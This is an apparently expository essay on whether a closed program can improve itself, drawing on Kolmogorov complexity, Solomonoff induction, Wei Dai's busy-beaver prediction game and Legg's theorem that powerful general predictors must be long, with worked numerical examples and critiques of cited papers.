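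His example of the difference is the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that reveals more swirls however far one zooms in. A single short equation generates all of it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Similarly, a short program can go through all formal proofs in order until it reaches one of Fermat's Last Theorem. No mathematician would call that proof simple, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low, perhaps lower than that of a particular student's calculus homework.

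The simulated evolution in the same essay shows that greater ability doesn't require greater complexity. After trillions of rounds of selection, the winner of the tournament can beat every organism in the first generation, yet it is no more complex than the tournament's rules, up to the constant.

A mind's Kolmogorov complexity can also rise without its predictions improving. Yudkowsky points out that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" raises it. Someone who edits the simulated organisms to make them fitter adds little complexity, because a description of the result can state the aim and leave out the individual edits. Changes made for no purpose add complexity fastest, and they usually do harm.

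Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, in which a civilisation grows to span many galaxies. The person who wrote the program is far more complex than the civilisation, since it takes many more than 400 bits to single out one human brain. By the same reasoning, a single mind within the civilisation can be far more complex than the whole civilisation, and he asks which of the two would be more powerful. The example shows that low complexity alone doesn't limit a system to low ability, but it requires more computing power than anyone could ever build, so it doesn't show that short programs are capable in practice.

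Yudkowsky agrees that a closed mind has some limit. He puts it at about the mathematical ability of a simulated civilisation whose size is too large to write in ordinary notation, and adds that a mind running on a laptop might fall well short of that. This is compatible with Kmin, since a certain accuracy may require a certain complexity, as with the coin flips, even though that complexity is not enough to produce it.

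### Improvement within a fixed set of programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a formal model that doesn't use complexity. It starts with a finite set of programs, each with a score, where lower is better. The current program draws a program from the set according to its own fixed probabilities. If the drawn program has a better score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current program draws again. The score is meant to measure how well a program finds better programs, so Wang defines it as the expected number of steps from that program to the best one in the set.

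One example has four programs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, of which *a* is the best. Program *b* proposes *a* with probability 0.75 and *c* with probability 0.25. Program *c* proposes each of the four equally often. Program *d* proposes *b* with probability 0.58 and itself with probability 0.42. If *c* kept running until it proposed *a*, it would need four steps on average. If it can instead hand over to *b*, which is better at finding *a*, the average falls to 2⅔, and this reduction comes entirely from improving the improver. Each program's score is its average number of steps to reach *a* when such handovers are allowed: 0 for *a*, 1⅓ for *b*, 2⅔ for *c* and about 3.06 for *d*.

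Wang then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The first program proposed every member of the set with equal probability, and each of the others proposed only 10 to 100 members. The expected number of steps to the best program grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached the best program.

Nothing in the model links a good score to high complexity, and the best program could be the simplest in the set. The random proposals keep the system from being closed, but they hardly affect the complexity of the outcome. "The program in this set with the lowest score" describes the winner whatever proposals led to it, so the winner is at most a constant more complex than the set and the scores together. Specifying any intermediate program takes at most about 20 more bits, enough to give its position in a list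 of 2²⁰ programs.

The speed of the search is less impressive than it looks, because Wang's method computes the scores by working backwards from the best program, which must be known before the search begins. Wang acknowledges that computing the scores took longer than checking every program in the set would have. The "programs" are also just lists of probabilities, with no code to run. A practical version would need a way to score one program without examining all the others, which Wang leaves as an open problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no procedure that always gives an answer can accept every strict improvement and reject everything else.

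### One successor and the whole history

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, agree that a successor can be simpler than its predecessor. They consider a chain of formal systems F₀, F₁, F₂, …, each with its own language, axioms and rules of inference, and each meant to settle a question that the one before could not decide. They write that K(Fₙ₊₁) < K(Fₙ) is "entirely possible", because a successor may compress what its predecessor stored in several places. But they argue that the complexity of the history Hₙ, the list of all the systems from F₀ to Fₙ, has to grow.

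The growth depends on an assumption they call persistent algorithmic novelty. It requires every new system to contain some information that no short program could work out from the history so far, and the amount required rises slowly with n. Under this assumption the complexity of the history increases by at least a fixed number of bits per generation. They then prove that a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed starting state and a fixed computable rule for changing it, can't generate such a history on its own. If A stands for the rule and the starting state together, then

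K(Hₙ) ≤ K(A) + 2 log₂ n + c

If each generation added one bit, a million generations would add a million bits, but the inequality allows a total increase of about 40 bits plus a constant.

This inequality is the non-growth bound for a chain of successors, except that the program running the chain prints every system it passes through instead of only the last. The theorem is therefore sound, but most of its content is already in the assumption that the history adds new information at a steady rate, which a closed system can't do.

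Hegelich and colleagues make a slip in the derivation. They use a standard rule for the joint complexity of two objects, which is accurate only up to a term that depends on the objects' lengths. They use n for both a bound on those lengths and the generation number, but a history can be much longer than its number of generations. This doesn't affect the theorem, which, as they note, needs only that the complexity of the history eventually outgrows 2 log₂ n. They also offer a weaker assumption that guarantees this directly.

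More importantly for self-improvement, better predictors don't have to satisfy the assumption. Let Pₙ be a program that computes the first n binary digits of π and gives every later digit a probability of 0.5. Its loss on the first million digits is 1,000,000 − n bits. If each program writes the next by raising n by one, the loss falls in every generation for a million generations. The complexity of the whole history grows only with the logarithm of n, because a short program can generate every step. Hegelich and colleagues distinguish open-ended intelligence, the subject of their theorem, from getting better at a fixed task, so this example doesn't contradict the theorem. But it shows that the theorem doesn't prevent a closed program from improving its predictions.

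Hegelich and colleagues list four things that could change over time to sustain an open-ended history: the system's language, its transition rules, the external information available to it, and its description of itself. The non-growth bound implies that only external information helps. If the system changes its own language, rules or self-description by a computable procedure, that procedure was already part of the fixed architecture.

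They accept that connecting several such systems makes one larger fixed system, and propose that the group also needs a lasting shared memory of unlimited size. Such a memory does remove one restriction, since a group with finitely many possible states must eventually repeat itself. But the machine that defines Kolmogorov complexity already has unlimited memory, and the inequality still holds for it. Deterministic agents that share unlimited memory but observe nothing outside the group are still a closed system, so they can fill that memory only with what follows from their own programs. Where the paper derives new information for an individual agent, the information comes from signals in the environment that other agents have picked up.

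## How ideal and non-ideal Bayesian reasoners differ in program size

In the example of the thrown ball, the better predictor was also the simpler one. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives a general reason to expect this. Specifying an ideal Bayesian reasoner requires only its prior (the weights it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data), which a short program can give. A full description of a non-ideal reasoner has to include exactly which mistakes it makes. Flawed reasoners can therefore be almost arbitrarily complex, and by this argument all of them are worse than the short ideal program.

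### Prediction with a mixture

A Bayesian predictor starts with several hypotheses and a weight for each. Suppose the data are a stream of 0s and 1s. Under hypothesis A every digit is 0, under B the digits alternate starting with 0, and under C each digit is a fair coin flip. Let A have weight 1/2, and let B and C have weight 1/4 each.

After each digit, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that digit. If the stream begins 0, 1, the weight of A falls to zero, B keeps its 1/4, and C drops to 1/16. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. B gives probability 1 to the next digit being 0, and C gives it 0.5, so the mixture gives it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

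A mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. This is because the probability the mixture gives to a whole sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities its hypotheses give to it, which is at least w times the probability given by that one hypothesis. If the stream alternates forever, B has zero log loss and the mixture has at most 2 bits in total, however long the stream is. The bound holds for every sequence, including those that fit none of the hypotheses.

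### The Solomonoff mixture

Solomonoff's idea was to use every program as a hypothesis and to weight each by 2 to the minus its length. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the total weight behind a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x if coin flips supply the program, since any particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up. The prediction that a 1 will follow x is M(x1)/M(x). *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls this ratio a weight instead of a probability, because the ratios for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. The sum can fall short because some programs print x and then nothing more.

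Some programs also turn further coin flips into output, such as a stream of digits that is 90% 1s. The sum therefore covers random sources as well as fixed sequences. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, describe it as a Bayesian mixture of every computable probability distribution.

Let μ be the true source of the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The weight of μ in the mixture is at least 2^(−K(μ)−c) for some constant c, so the guarantee becomes

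loss of M ≤ loss of μ + K(μ) + c

Over any number of digits, the mixture loses at most K(μ) + c bits more than a predictor that uses the true source μ from the start. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the extra loss averages at most about 0.001 bits per digit over the first million digits, and this average keeps shrinking. If the source has no randomness, μ has zero loss, so all of the mixture's loss is extra loss. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to it, so the mixture makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses in total.

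Solomonoff's bound on total expected error follows by averaging over the sequences that the source might produce. Write Mₜ and μₜ for the probabilities that the mixture and the source give to the t-th digit being 1:

Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · (K(μ) + c)

For a source of 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347, ignoring the constant. The average squared error over a million digits is then at most 0.00035, so the mixture's probabilities are typically within 0.02 of the true ones.

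### Why no program computes it, and what a short program can do

Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions to within 0.01. A second program could use it to build a sequence, adding at each step the digit with the lower computed probability. The mixture gives each of these digits a probability of at most 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits per digit. After 20,000 digits it has lost at least 19,400 bits, and the loss keeps growing. But if the second program is 10,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss on that program's output can never exceed 10,000 bits plus the constant. This contradiction means that no program can compute the mixture's predictions to within 0.01.

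The Solomonoff mixture has a short definition, but no program of any size makes its predictions. This is a problem for the claim that an ideal reasoner has a small program. The reply contains a partial acknowledgement in a parenthesis, which adds that one would also need "an approximation scheme to keep things computable".

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) describes a short scheme for approximating M(x). It counts only programs of at most L bits whose output begins with x within T steps. Raising L or T can only add programs, so the sum approaches M(x) from below. The scheme's own program hardly grows as these limits rise, because even a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ steps takes very few bits to write.

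Each prediction can rise or fall as computing continues, because it is a ratio of two sums that both rise. Suppose that after a day of computing, the programs that continue x with 0 have a total weight of 0.010 and those that continue it with 1 have 0.002. The prediction for 0 is 83 per cent. On the second day, a six-bit program that has been running since the start prints x followed by 1, which adds 1/64 to the second total. The prediction for 0 falls to 36 per cent. No program can work out in general how long to wait before such changes become negligible, since a program that could do so would compute the mixture.

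Any version of the ideal reasoner that stops at fixed limits is a computable predictor, so Legg's theorem that powerful general predictors must be long applies to it. It keeps the ideal's error bound only for programs that fit within those limits. A short program can therefore be designed to approximate the ideal, but it won't have the same error bound.

Zenil and colleagues tried length-limited sums on a small scale. They wrote 11,250 generators of binary sequences, picked 48 as targets, gave each prediction method 16 digits and scored its guesses on the next 64. With descriptions of up to 26 bits allowed, weighting the generators by length, as Solomonoff did, gave 65.4 per cent correct guesses. Giving equal weight to every generator that fitted the 16 digits did best, with 74.8 per cent. Searching through explicit programs was therefore useful here even without Solomonoff's weighting, since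 a small neural network trained on the same digits got only 54.4 per cent, little better than chance. The targets came in equal numbers from four families, not in proportion to 2 to the minus their length, so there was little reason to expect a preference for short descriptions to help.

### Wei Dai's prediction game

Even the uncomputable mixture may not be ideal. In 2008 the programmer Wei Dai, commenting on *Complexity and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which a human mathematician seemed to beat the mixture.

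In the game, players predict a sequence built from busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting program of size n takes, and it grows faster than any function a program can compute. The sequence is BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. In the middle of a long run of ones, the players state the probability that another zero will ever come. Dai argued that the mixture's probability approaches 0 as the ones continue, while that of a mathematician who suspects the rule never falls below some positive level.

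Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician's brain is presumably computable. If so, the probabilities the mathematician gives for each next digit are already one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and he can't beat the mixture by more than a constant. Dai first answered that the mathematician doesn't update like a Bayesian. When another 1 appears, the mathematician doesn't lower his confidence in the rule, but concludes that the next busy beaver number is larger than he thought.

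On further thought, Dai corrected this in a mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), granting that a computable human could not beat the mixture in a prediction game. During the run of BB(101) ones, any probability for "the next digit is 0" that the mathematician could write in ordinary notation would be far too high. He would need something like 1/BB(101), which he can't compute. If the game requires ordinary numbers, his answers contradict one another. If it allows expressions like 1/BB(101), the distribution he has in mind is uncomputable, and the mixture's guarantee doesn't cover it.

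Within two weeks Dai proposed a new example. A being with a machine that can compute the mixture builds a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability, as in the proof that no program computes the mixture. The mixture's best guess is therefore wrong every time, and the program "always predict 0", which is right infinitely often, beats it by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky objected to this scoring because the mixture's probabilities on such a sequence should drift towards 50 per cent, so its log loss would exceed that of a program treating the digits as coin flips by only a finite amount. Dai accepted the point about log loss, provided that nobody may state beliefs in uncomputable notation.

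His last version replaces guesses with bets and needs no adversary. The stream is built from BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), .... In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A human who knows how fast the numbers grow bets on 1 every time. The mixture gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in every round that a short program can single out, such as the round at exactly twice the previous number. A player who follows the mixture bets on 0 in those rounds and forgoes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each time, infinitely often.

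Dai's title refers to a more general difficulty, which is that no probability distribution can favour everything that has a short description. For any distribution over the whole numbers, the smallest number whose probability is below some tiny threshold has a short description, as long as the threshold takes only a few symbols to write. A distribution that favoured everything with a short description ought to give this number a much higher probability. The Solomonoff mixture favours what a short *program* can produce, which is a narrower class. Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, leaves open whether an AI that approximates the mixture would do as well in practice as any other agent people might build, even if its beliefs were wrong.

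Troynikov's step 2 still fails. His argument is about successors that are programs, and no program can predict better than the mixture by more than a constant if predictions are measured by log loss.

### How many bits a mistake takes

A numerical example helps in assessing the reply's claim about flawed reasoners. Suppose the task is to say whether each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime. A program that tries all possible divisors might take 200 bits and make no mistakes. Suppose its answers are then changed on 100 numbers chosen at random. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 numbers out of 1,000, so a list identifying the chosen numbers takes about 464 bits and almost certainly can't be made much shorter. The flawed program therefore has a complexity of about 664 bits. Deleting the list would make the program about 464 bits shorter and correct all 100 mistakes.

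The effect grows with the number of situations. With a million numbers and errors on a random tenth of them, listing the errors takes about 469,000 bits. If each question had ten possible answers instead of two, the program would also need about 3.2 bits per error to specify which wrong answer it gives.

But the size of the list doesn't measure how bad the reasoner is:

| Wrong answers out of 1,000, at random | Bits needed to identify them |
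|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 464 |
| 500 | 995 |
| 900 | 464 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

A program that is always wrong needs no list, because it can compute the right answer and give the opposite.

Mistakes that follow a rule take hardly any bits either. Consider a program that accepts 2, 3 and 5 as primes, rejects all their other multiples, and calls everything else above 1 prime. It gets 49, 77 and 91 wrong, among others. Up to 1,000 it makes exactly 100 mistakes, as many as the program with the random list, yet it is about as short as the perfect one. It has no list to delete, so improving it requires replacing its rule with a better one.

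Real programs seldom contain a list of random errors. Their mistakes mostly come from shortcuts, missing cases and wrong assumptions, so some are closer to the divisibility example. Others may depend on accidents, such as a neural network's random starting weights, which can take many bits to describe. The reply shows that flawed reasoners can be very complex, but not that they usually are.

A good predictor can also be long, because it stores knowledge. If the task is to recall 1,000 recorded coin flips, a perfect program needs about 1,000 bits. A program that stores 800 of the flips and answers "heads" for the rest needs about 800 bits and gets roughly 100 flips wrong. Here, leaving out 200 flips both shortens the program and causes its mistakes.

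| | Good predictor | Bad predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Full test for primes: about 200 bits, no errors | Always answers "prime": a few dozen bits, 832 errors |
| Long | Stored record of coin flips: about 1,000 bits, no errors | Test for primes with 500 random errors: about 1,200 bits |

The stored record is also a counterexample to the claim that every complex reasoner is worse than the ideal one. If the Solomonoff mixture starts without having seen any of the flips, it almost certainly loses close to 1,000 bits predicting them, while the program with the record loses none. This is consistent with the mixture's guarantee, because the record's weight in the mixture is only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The mixture has a short definition partly because it starts without knowledge, which also causes its early losses. A Bayesian reasoner with the record in its prior would still update perfectly, but its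 program would be 1,000 bits longer. The reply is correct that a prior determines an ideal reasoner, but the prior need not be short.

A successor simpler than its predecessor may therefore have dropped either random errors or facts. The reply's conclusion that lower complexity doesn't make a successor worse still holds, but lower complexity doesn't make it better either.

### Do language models approximate the mixture?

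Language models are long programs that predict well, and some researchers think they do so by approximating the Solomonoff mixture. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model to lower its average log loss on text.

Zenil and colleagues describe three lines of work that connect neural networks to Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and others trained networks on sequences produced by universal machines, hoping the networks would learn to predict as the mixture does. Young and Witbrock hypothesize that Transformers, the type of network behind language models, approximate the mixture better than any other existing method, and they examine evidence for and against this. Wan and Mei go further and claim that training for low loss approximates Solomonoff's weights and that next-token prediction approximates his method.

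Wan and Mei's argument uses the link between prediction and compression. A trained model can encode a string x in about as many bits as its log loss on x. The model, the code and a decoder together form a program that prints x, and the total weight of all such programs can't exceed M(x). Lower loss means shorter codes and therefore more weight. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but deny that it proves the claim, because the rest of the mixture may not become negligible when one family of programs gains weight. They report that Wan and Mei explicitly assume in a later version that the family's weight is close to M(x), which is the point in dispute.

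Their own argument starts from the training objective. Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data, and the objective does not weight programs by length. Low loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to weight programs this way, though they don't claim that it never could. This argument is part of a longer one about whether models can improve in closed training loops.

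They also ran a test. To compare a model with a mixture, one must be able to compute the mixture, so they used a small class of 177,591 programs, each of which produces an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2:

| Kind of program | Number | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One digit forever | 3 | 3.58 |
| A repeating block of two to five digits | 360 | 6.17 to 12.25 |
| Next digit depends on the last one | 81 | 9.34 |
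| Next digit depends on the last two | 177,147 | 20.43 |

Weighting each program by 2^(−length) gives a program of the first kind about 117,000 times the weight of one of the last kind.

The baseline was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a standard predictor that uses only how often each digit has occurred so far and does not favor short programs. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. The reference mixture that Zenil and colleagues built fell 3.316 bits behind. A neural network trained on sequences from the class fell 112.4 bits behind, and the gap was still growing.

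They then tested 26 checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five families, ranging from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each model read sequences of digits, and the researchers rescaled its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 to add up to one. After 24 digits, every checkpoint trailed the code by more than 3.32 bits on its worst sequence. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Random guessing loses only 38 bits over 24 digits, so the worst checkpoint must have given wrong digits high probability many times.

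The 3.32-bit limit is less informative than it looks because it depends on the weight of 0.10, which Zenil and colleagues chose. In the full Solomonoff mixture, the code's weight is 2^−L, up to a constant factor, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for the code. If L is 100, the mixture could trail the code by about 100 bits and still be a Solomonoff mixture. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might stay within a larger constant. A mixture can't fall behind without limit, so they followed some checkpoints for 256 digits. Three levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind the code. Three others kept falling further behind, though 256 digits are too few to show that they would never stop.

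A second test was whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' probabilities. None could in 80 of 91 runs, and in the other 11 the models' outputs varied too much between readings to tell. The models failed because they gave some probability to sequences that no program in the class produces. But the Solomonoff mixture includes every program, so it would fail in the same way.

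The test also did not establish that larger models come closer to a length-weighted mixture. Larger models resembled the mixture more in one family and less in another. When the researchers put a space after each digit, much of the trend in the first family disappeared, and one model moved from one end of the scale to beyond the other. The three checkpoints that levelled off also gave the most probability to tokens other than the three digits, and the rescaling discards that probability. Zenil and colleagues restrict their conclusions to models used as next-digit predictors on this class and in this format. The test neither proves nor refutes the claim that language models approximate the mixture.

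A secondary result from Zenil and colleagues bears on how much information a flawed reasoner's mistakes contain. They compared how different models departed from every possible mixture of the class. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. If the errors were independent random lists, the correlations would be near zero, and a description of one model's errors would not help describe another's. They call the family comparison exploratory and warn that their fitting method may have produced part of the correlation.

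## The theorem that powerful general predictors must be long

In the examples so far where a short program beat a long one, both faced the same fixed data: the flight of a ball, the primes up to 1,000, or the digits of π. A general predictor has to learn from whatever data it gets, without knowing in advance what kind that will be. Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. This is the strongest mathematical support for Troynikov's claim that better predictors are longer, and a commenter in the thread about his argument cited it as a reason to take the argument seriously.

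### Learning with finitely many mistakes

Legg doesn't use log loss. He considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, and predictors that answer with a single digit. A predictor p learns the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if it makes only finitely many mistakes, which means that for some number m

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m

The predictor can make any number of mistakes before that point, and nobody has to be able to tell which mistake is the last. It can take any finite time to produce each answer, and it has unlimited data.

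By this standard, a very simple predictor can learn very complex sequences. Take a million coin flips followed by zeros forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a program that always predicts 0 learns it, because it gets about half a million of the flips wrong and then makes no more mistakes. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating sequence by finding the shortest block whose repetition fits all the digits so far and predicting that the repetition will continue. If the repeating block is a gigabyte of random data, the sequence has a complexity of about eight billion bits, but the program still learns it and makes its last mistake before the second gigabyte ends.

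Every computable sequence has a perfect predictor that is not much more complex than the sequence itself. Given a program that generates the sequence, the predictor can count the digits it has seen, run the generator until it has printed one more digit than that, and return the last digit printed. This predictor makes no mistakes and is only a constant longer than the generator.

So each sequence has a predictor, and some short predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. Legg asks whether a single short predictor could learn all the sequences up to some high complexity.

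### Every predictor fails on a sequence about as simple as itself

No predictor can learn to predict every sequence, because for any predictor p, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s that p gets wrong at every digit. The first digit is the opposite of what p predicts before it has seen any data. Each later digit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the digits before it. For example, if p always predicts 0, the sequence is 1111….

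A program can generate the sequence by running p and inverting each answer. The program needs only p and a fixed instruction, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. If the predictor gives probabilities or picks its answers at random, the program can choose the less likely digit each time, as in the proof that no program computes the Solomonoff mixture. The predictor then does no better than a coin flip.

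Call the largest n for which p learns every sequence of complexity up to n the *reach* of p. Since p fails on a sequence of complexity at most K(p) + c, its reach must be lower than that:

reach(p) < K(p) + c

If the inverting instruction takes 100 bits, a predictor with a complexity of 5,000 bits can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 5,100 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor needs a complexity of about a million bits. More time and data don't change this, because the proof holds even if the predictor has unlimited amounts of both.

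The statistician Philip Dawid had noticed something similar in 1985. Legg credits him with observing that every statistical forecasting system fails on some sequences, and that a system for a whole family of probability distributions must be more complex than a system for any one of them. But Dawid didn't use a specific measure of complexity or consider how complex the sequences on which systems fail are.

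The sequence that defeats one predictor may be easy for another. A program that always predicts 1 learns 1111… without a mistake. Legg therefore also looked for individual sequences that no short predictor can learn. He constructed them by combining short predictors into one program and taking the opposite of each of its predictions. For a given number n, this program collects all the predictors shorter than n bits. It has no other way to identify which programs always return an answer, so it has to store how many of these predictors there are, which takes about n bits. At each step, it uses the prediction of the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far.

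Inverting the committee's prediction at each digit produces a sequence on which the member in the lead is always wrong. Eventually another member takes the lead and starts making mistakes too. Every member's total grows without limit, so no predictor shorter than n bits learns this sequence. The sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n bits.

### A predictor that comes close to the limit

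The theorem gives a minimum length for a predictor of reach n. Legg also constructed a predictor that is only slightly longer than this minimum. It consists of a fixed set of instructions and one number, h, which is the number of programs of at most n bits that print digits forever.

Suppose there are only five programs and three of them never stop printing, so h is 3. To predict the hundredth digit, the predictor runs all five in parallel until three have printed a hundred digits. It discards any of those three whose first 99 digits differ from the observed ones. If any are left, it returns the hundredth digit printed by whichever comes first in a fixed order.

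This can go wrong early on, because a program that will stall after 5,000 digits may be among the first three to print a hundred. Once more digits are needed than either of the two stalling programs prints, only the three that never stall can print enough. If one of these three generates the observed sequence, the data eventually rule out those that disagree with it, and the mistakes end.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,001 + 20 = 1,021 bits. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits is therefore between 1,000 bits minus a constant and about 1,021 bits plus another constant.

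The number h takes up almost all of this length. The instructions are the same for every n, so adding them to a short program that computes h would give a short predictor with a reach of 1,000, which the theorem rules out. Legg's proof shows that h exists but gives no way to find it.

### The ceiling on a closed chain of successors

Together, Legg's theorem and the non-growth bound limit the reach of every program in a closed chain of successors. The n-th program has complexity at most K(P₁) + K(n) + c, so its reach can exceed the seed's complexity by at most K(n) plus a constant.

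Since K(n) has no upper limit, this still allows a chain to climb forever, though extremely slowly. A variation on Legg's committee rules that out. Let Q be a predictor that contains the seed and runs the chain a little further each time it sees a new digit. Q scores every program written so far by adding its generation number to the number of mistakes it has made on the sequence observed so far. Q then predicts with the lowest-scoring program.

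Suppose the 5,000th program learns some sequence after making 200 mistakes. Its score never rises above 5,200, so Q never has reason to use a program from a later generation than that. Among the earlier ones, Q abandons any whose mistakes keep mounting. It eventually settles on a program that makes no further mistakes, so Q learns the sequence too. The same reasoning applies to any sequence and any generation, which means that Q learns everything that any program in the chain can learn. Yet Q is only a constant longer than the seed. No program in the chain can have a greater reach than Q, so

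reach(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + c for every n

This holds as long as every program in the chain always returns a prediction, as Legg requires.

One version of Troynikov's conclusion is therefore true. If "better" means having a greater reach, no descendant of a closed 10,000-bit seed can have a reach much above 10,000, even after infinitely many generations. This result depends on the chain being closed but, unlike his step 2, not on the seed being the shortest program of its kind. It allows improvement to start but limits how far it can go.

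Legg extends the theorem to agents that act to earn rewards. To choose well, such an agent has to predict which actions lead to rewards, so a powerful one must also be long.

### Room below the ceiling

A long program can have a small reach. The seed that always predicts 0 never uses its table of eight million random bits. It can't learn 1111…, which a program of perhaps 20 bits generates, so its reach is below 20 bits, nearly eight million bits under the ceiling.

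A closed seed is unlikely to reach this ceiling. Legg's construction needs the number h, and a seed contains h only if someone put it there or it got there by luck. Legg also proves that, beyond some n, a fixed set of axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor has a reach of n. The ceiling is therefore the most that a seed of a given length could achieve, and is a poor guide to what a typical one will achieve.

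Reach also depends entirely on the simplest sequence that a predictor fails to learn. The program that looks for repetitions can learn sequences with a complexity of eight billion bits, but it never learns the binary digits of π, which a program of perhaps a thousand bits can generate, so its reach is below that. A successor that could also learn π, the primes and the orbits of the planets would be far more useful, but its reach might not change if it still failed on some other simple sequence. Troynikov defined intelligence as making correct predictions about the state of the world. Reach is a much stricter test, because it depends on the worst case over all computable sequences, most of which have nothing to do with the world.

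A third kind of improvement affects how fast a predictor learns but not its reach. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares several ways to predict with a weighted set of hypotheses, one of which is the true source of the data. One predictor averages over all the hypotheses, as the Solomonoff mixture does. Another always uses the hypothesis with the highest current weight. Error is measured by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the true source starts with weight w, the total expected error is at most ln(1/w) for the first predictor and 21/w for the second.

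For a source with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, these limits are about 14 and about 22 million. Legg and colleagues note that the higher limit is often far too pessimistic, though the error is that large in some cases. Both predictors end up with the right probabilities, so they score equally under a criterion that ignores early mistakes. A program that replaced the second predictor with the first could avoid millions of mistakes without extending the range of sources it can predict.

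### Why the short ideal is no exception

The Solomonoff mixture can be defined in a few lines and learns every sequence that a program can generate. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't a program. A program can approximate the mixture, but the sequences it can learn depend on the time allowed for each answer.

Legg describes a predictor of this kind. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output agrees with the digits so far, and predicts with the first of these in a fixed order. The predictor's length doesn't depend on the sequence, and might be 500 bits. Yet it learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th digit within 2ⁿ steps, for all but a finite number of digits at the start. These sequences include any that anyone could compute to a useful length.

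This predictor fails on the sequence S made by inverting its own predictions. S has a complexity of perhaps 600 bits but is very slow to generate. The hundredth digit alone requires running about 2¹⁰⁰ programs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps each, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A predictor with a longer time limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would learn S but fail on another sequence that is even slower to generate.

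No fast predictor can learn S either, however long the predictor is. Suppose a predictor F makes its n-th prediction within 2^(n/2) steps and learns S. After its last mistake, F could generate the rest of S by treating each of its predictions as the next digit. It would then produce the n-th digit of S in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. Legg's 500-bit predictor would then learn S as well, but that predictor gets every digit of S wrong. So F can't learn S, and its reach is below 600.

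This makes the ceiling on closed self-improvement much less important in practice. A predictor slower than F would need at least 2¹⁵⁰ steps for its 300th prediction, which no computer will ever carry out. If the assumed lengths are about right, every predictor that people can run on long sequences therefore has a reach below 600, regardless of its program's length. A closed seed of a million bits has a ceiling of about a million, but the reach of its usable descendants will stay below 600 however much better they get at predicting real data.

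Legg saw that the problem came from running time. He considered restricting the theory to sequences that a program can generate quickly, but his short predictor then learns all of them, which makes the question trivial. He suggested that a more useful theory would have to limit both the generators and the predictors, and perhaps also consider how quickly a predictor learns.

The conflict between a short ideal and its computable versions also arises in Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of universal machine, but its defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The method is also uncomputable, but they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these two replies are in tension because the approximations don't always converge.

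Approximating an ideal agent is harder than approximating an ideal predictor. The ideal agent in this tradition is AIXI, which predicts using Solomonoff's method and chooses actions to maximize expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, proved that no program can converge on AIXI's choices by repeatedly revising its answers, though a program can converge in this way on the choices of an agent whose expected reward is nearly as high.

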